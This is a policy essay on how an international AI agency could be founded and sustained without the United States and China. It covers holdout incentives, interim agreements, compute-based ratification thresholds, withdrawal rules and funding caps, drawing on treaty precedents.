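Countries other than the United States and China produce a little over half of the world's output, so their markets matter to any AI company. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Members could agree that passing a single inspection would give a developer access to all their markets, and some American developers might accept this even if their government stayed out. But the inspections would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs.

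**Incident reporting.** AI agents can break into computers in any country, so many of the victims would be in member states. Member states could require companies and public bodies on their territory to report every serious incident, wherever the AI system came from. The monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty is an encouraging precedent because it detected North Korea's tests even though North Korea never signed the treaty. However, a training run doesn't shake the ground in other countries as a nuclear test does, so the agency would mostly learn about dangerous systems after they had done some harm.

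**Research and standards.** Members could pay for safety research, publish the results and agree on how to test models. Their standards might spread because companies prefer one set of tests to many. Great powers would have little reason to object, since none of this would bind them.

All of these jobs are worth doing, but none would stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model at home.

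### The case for waiting for the great powers

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so partial coverage is of little use to them. They expect the United States and China to be able to bring in nearly all other states, but nobody expects forty middle-sized states to be able to get those two to join.

They also argue that delay is risky. The longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that AI chips will have spread, chipmaking bottlenecks will have loosened, and AI will have sped up AI research. Any of these could make reliable inspection impossible. If middle powers spent five years building an agency without the great powers, it might be too late to inspect anything important by the time the agency was ready.

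MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion for a joint AGI project. In a Forethought note, he prefers an American-led coalition to a UN-led project, mainly because it is more feasible and would need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. He argues that the United States would gain other countries' money and researchers, priority access to chips, and better protection of the supply chain.

A smaller agency could also do harm if the great powers cited it as proof that the world already had one. But waiting for them is risky too, because they might never agree, and if they did, they would write the terms. Whether to wait should depend on what the agency does. An agency for standards, research and incident reports can begin without either power, but one that limits frontier training needs both, because limits on the other countries alone would mostly push the training to places without inspections.

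### Drawing in the holdouts

An agency that starts without a great power needs ways to attract it later that don't give it control.

The most obvious response to a great power staying out is to reserve some benefits for members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the MIRI draft with the fifteen-member council, would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate large groups of AI chips. MacAskill's milder treaty would let members buy the best chips. Non-members that obeyed the limits on training would get access to approved models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that broke the limits would lose all AI-related trade.

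MacAskill usefully separates obeying the rules from joining the agency, since a great power might accept a limit on training but refuse to submit to a council. But both schemes assume that the coalition controls the supply of chips. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power runs on chips designed by Nvidia, a US company, so a coalition without the United States could not credibly offer or deny access to them. An offer of chips would also attract Brazil or Nigeria much more than it would attract the United States.

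Trade conditions have worked before. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from non-members. Companies in countries that stayed out risked losing customers, and eventually every UN member joined. The protocol had large advantages, though, because manufacturers were developing substitutes and the United States was one of its main supporters. An AI agency could attach its conditions to companies rather than governments, so that an American developer that admitted inspectors could sell in member states while the US government decided whether to join. The US government could forbid its companies to cooperate, but its own ban would then keep them out of those markets.

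The charter should also state what a latecomer would get. In the Law of the Sea case, the holdout gained by waiting, because other states rewrote the mining rules to please it. At the World Trade Organization, existing members have more bargaining power than applicants, and China had to negotiate for fifteen years before joining in 2001. An AI charter could fix the seat, votes and contribution of each great power. A power that joined in year six would pay its share of the set-up costs and accept the rules made in its absence. It could not bargain for better terms by staying out, although some members would surely be tempted to offer them.

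Reservations let a state join a treaty while rejecting a particular provision. If the charter bans them, states may get the same result by other means. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles, but in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI charter could allow narrow reservations, such as for a published list of military sites, and have them lapse after five years. It could also make them reciprocal, so that if the United States exempted 20 sites, China could exempt 20 as well. Each power would have a reason to keep its list short.

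### An interim agreement

Governments can also begin with temporary terms, which can last for decades. In 1947 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade expected it to become part of a new International Trade Organization. In 1950 President Truman gave up asking Congress to approve that organisation, but the agreement had applied provisionally since 1948 and needed no vote in the Senate. It lasted until 1995, and the United States took part throughout, though members could keep older laws that conflicted with some of the rules.

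That arrangement suited American politics, and an AI agreement could use the same method. But the temporary terms lasted 47 years, and Intelsat's interim agreement could have dragged on too.

A charter could put more pressure on the favoured state by gradually reducing its advantage until the members agreed on new terms. Suppose the United States joined with 40 per cent of the votes for five years, then lost four percentage points a year until the members agreed on a permanent share. Without an agreement, it would have 20 per cent after ten years. It would lose influence by delaying, but inspections would continue in the meantime. The United States might refuse to join on such terms, or leave before the reductions began.

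The deadline should be a calendar date, and it should fall early, while the other members still have chips, markets or expertise that the favoured state needs. MacAskill ties his deadline partly to the development of AGI, but governments could argue for years about whether that had happened.

### Forty states and 60 per cent of the computing power

A clause based on computing power is meant to ensure that the charter takes effect only when it will cover something important. For example, the charter could require ratification by 40 states that together hold 60 per cent of frontier computing power.

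The 40 states would be easy to find, since China's new organisation had 38 signatories within a month. The computing condition is difficult to meet. A state with a share *s* of the computing power can block the charter alone if the other states' combined share, 1 − *s*, is less than the threshold *t*.

On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States hold 28 per cent of the computing power, so the United States could block the clause alone. No other state could, since even without China the rest would have about 90 per cent. The United States could also meet the computing condition by itself. It would then need only 39 other ratifications, from states of any size, so the charter could take effect without China, Japan or any EU member.

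If the threshold is lowered to 30 per cent, the answer depends on what is measured. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States' share of AI data centre power capacity at 67 per cent in 2024 and projects 73 per cent for 2030. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the country's share of large computing clusters at about three quarters as of May 2025.

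| Measure | United States | Everyone else | Could the US block alone at 60 per cent? | At 30 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power delivered since 2022 | 72% | 28% | Yes | Yes |
| AI data-centre power capacity, 2024 | 67% | 33% | Yes | No |
| AI data-centre power capacity, 2030 (projected) | 73% | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | about 25% | Yes | Yes |

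The estimates differ by eight points, and a difference of two or three points would decide whether the United States has a veto at 30 per cent, so a conference that chose this threshold could not be sure it had removed the veto.

The one measure that removes the United States' veto would still allow another. If the United States stayed out, the other states would have 33 per cent and need 30, so any state with more than three percentage points, almost certainly including China, could block the charter.

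The Kyoto Protocol, for example, could take effect only once it was ratified by countries with 55 per cent of the emissions that counted. The United States had about 36 per cent, so it could not block the protocol alone. But after President Bush rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia first got a much larger allowance for the carbon its forests absorb, and it ratified only in November 2004, six months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

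The two powers could not block the charter, together or separately, if the threshold were no higher than the 18 per cent of computing power that the rest of the world holds. But at 18 per cent every other state with a significant share would have to ratify, so 10 per cent would be more realistic. The agency could then start with only a tenth of the world's computing power. With the present distribution of chips, any threshold above 28 per cent gives the United States a veto, and any lower threshold allows the agency to start without most of the world's computing power.

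The drafters would also have to define "frontier computing", which could mean the chips on a state's territory, the chips its companies own or the chips that train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever the machines stood, and points out that frontier developers use less than half of the total. The drafters should print the agreed shares in an annex, as the Kyoto negotiators did with 1990 emissions. Otherwise a state could gain a veto by building data centres while others were ratifying.

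A better solution is to let different parts of the charter take effect at different times. Once 40 states had ratified, the agency would open and begin work on standards, research and incident reports. The limits on training, and the inspections to enforce them, would start when members held 60 per cent of the computing power. The United States could then delay the inspections but could not keep the agency from opening, and no member would have to restrain its developers while most of their competitors were free of limits. However, the second stage might never come, and the agency could go on for thirty years, like the test-ban organisation, with good monitoring instruments but no right to inspect sites.

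The conference could instead copy the IAEA and name ten states with large shares of computing, chipmaking or the market for AI. The second stage would begin once any six of them had ratified. Blocking it would take five of the ten, so the United States and China could not do so even together. This would suit governments that cared more about the agency's independence than its reach.

### Leaving the agency

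A great power that has joined can still threaten to leave. Most treaties allow this after a period of notice, which can give a new government time to reverse the decision. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán decided in 2025 to leave the International Criminal Court, and its one-year notice would have taken effect on 2 June 2026. Péter Magyar's new government revoked it on 29 May, according to ABC Color's *La CPI celebra que Hungría frene su salida del tribunal* (2026). For an AI agency, a two-year notice period would have a fair chance of including an American election.

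A notice period does little if the departing state stops cooperating at once. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. This would remove the incentive to join, learn what others were doing and then leave. But the United States is very unlikely to sign a treaty under which leaving means giving up its AI industry, and if it did sign, nobody could make it comply.

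States also ignore such rules when they feel threatened. The landmine treaty does not let a country at war withdraw, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but they could do little else.

A great power that never joined can also persuade members to leave. In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign against the International Criminal Court that included pressing its 125 members to withdraw. Chad announced its departure four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Venezuela, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have also announced exits in the past year, though the last three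 blamed the court's selective justice. These five departures have not destroyed the court, but the State Department says it will now approach countries under American military protection, which include most of the middle powers that would found an AI agency.

### When the largest contributor stops paying

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the clearest recent case of a UN body losing its main funder. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had given about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, more than any other member. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the WHO had planned, and agreed to raise their regular contributions by 20 per cent. The WHO also planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff.

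When Congress approved American membership in the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, it reserved the right to leave but required the government to pay what it owed for the current year. The United States left with about $260 million unpaid, and the WHO had no way to collect it.

An AI agency could reduce this risk by limiting the share of its budget that any one member pays. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would divide costs by a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum share. On the UN's present scale, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20. If an AI agency with that scale cost $200 million a year and the United States left, the agency would lose $44 million, and the other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to replace it. With a maximum share of 10 per cent, the agency would lose $20 million and the others would pay 11 per cent more.

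With the ceiling holding both great powers at 10 per cent, the other members would pay about 38 per cent more than under the UN scale from the first day. Japan's bill would rise from about $14 million to $19 million. That is a small sum for a government that wants the agency to be independent, but Japan could fairly object to paying about as much as the country with most of the data centres. The agency could charge the owners of those data centres for inspections, and save part of each year's income until it could survive a year without its largest contributor.

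A great power can also remain a member but pay its dues late. Under the UN Charter, even a large contributor keeps its vote in the General Assembly until its arrears reach two full years of contributions. An AI charter could suspend a member's vote after six months. It would need an exception like the UN's for states too poor to pay, and the other members would have to be willing to enforce the rule against the United States or China.
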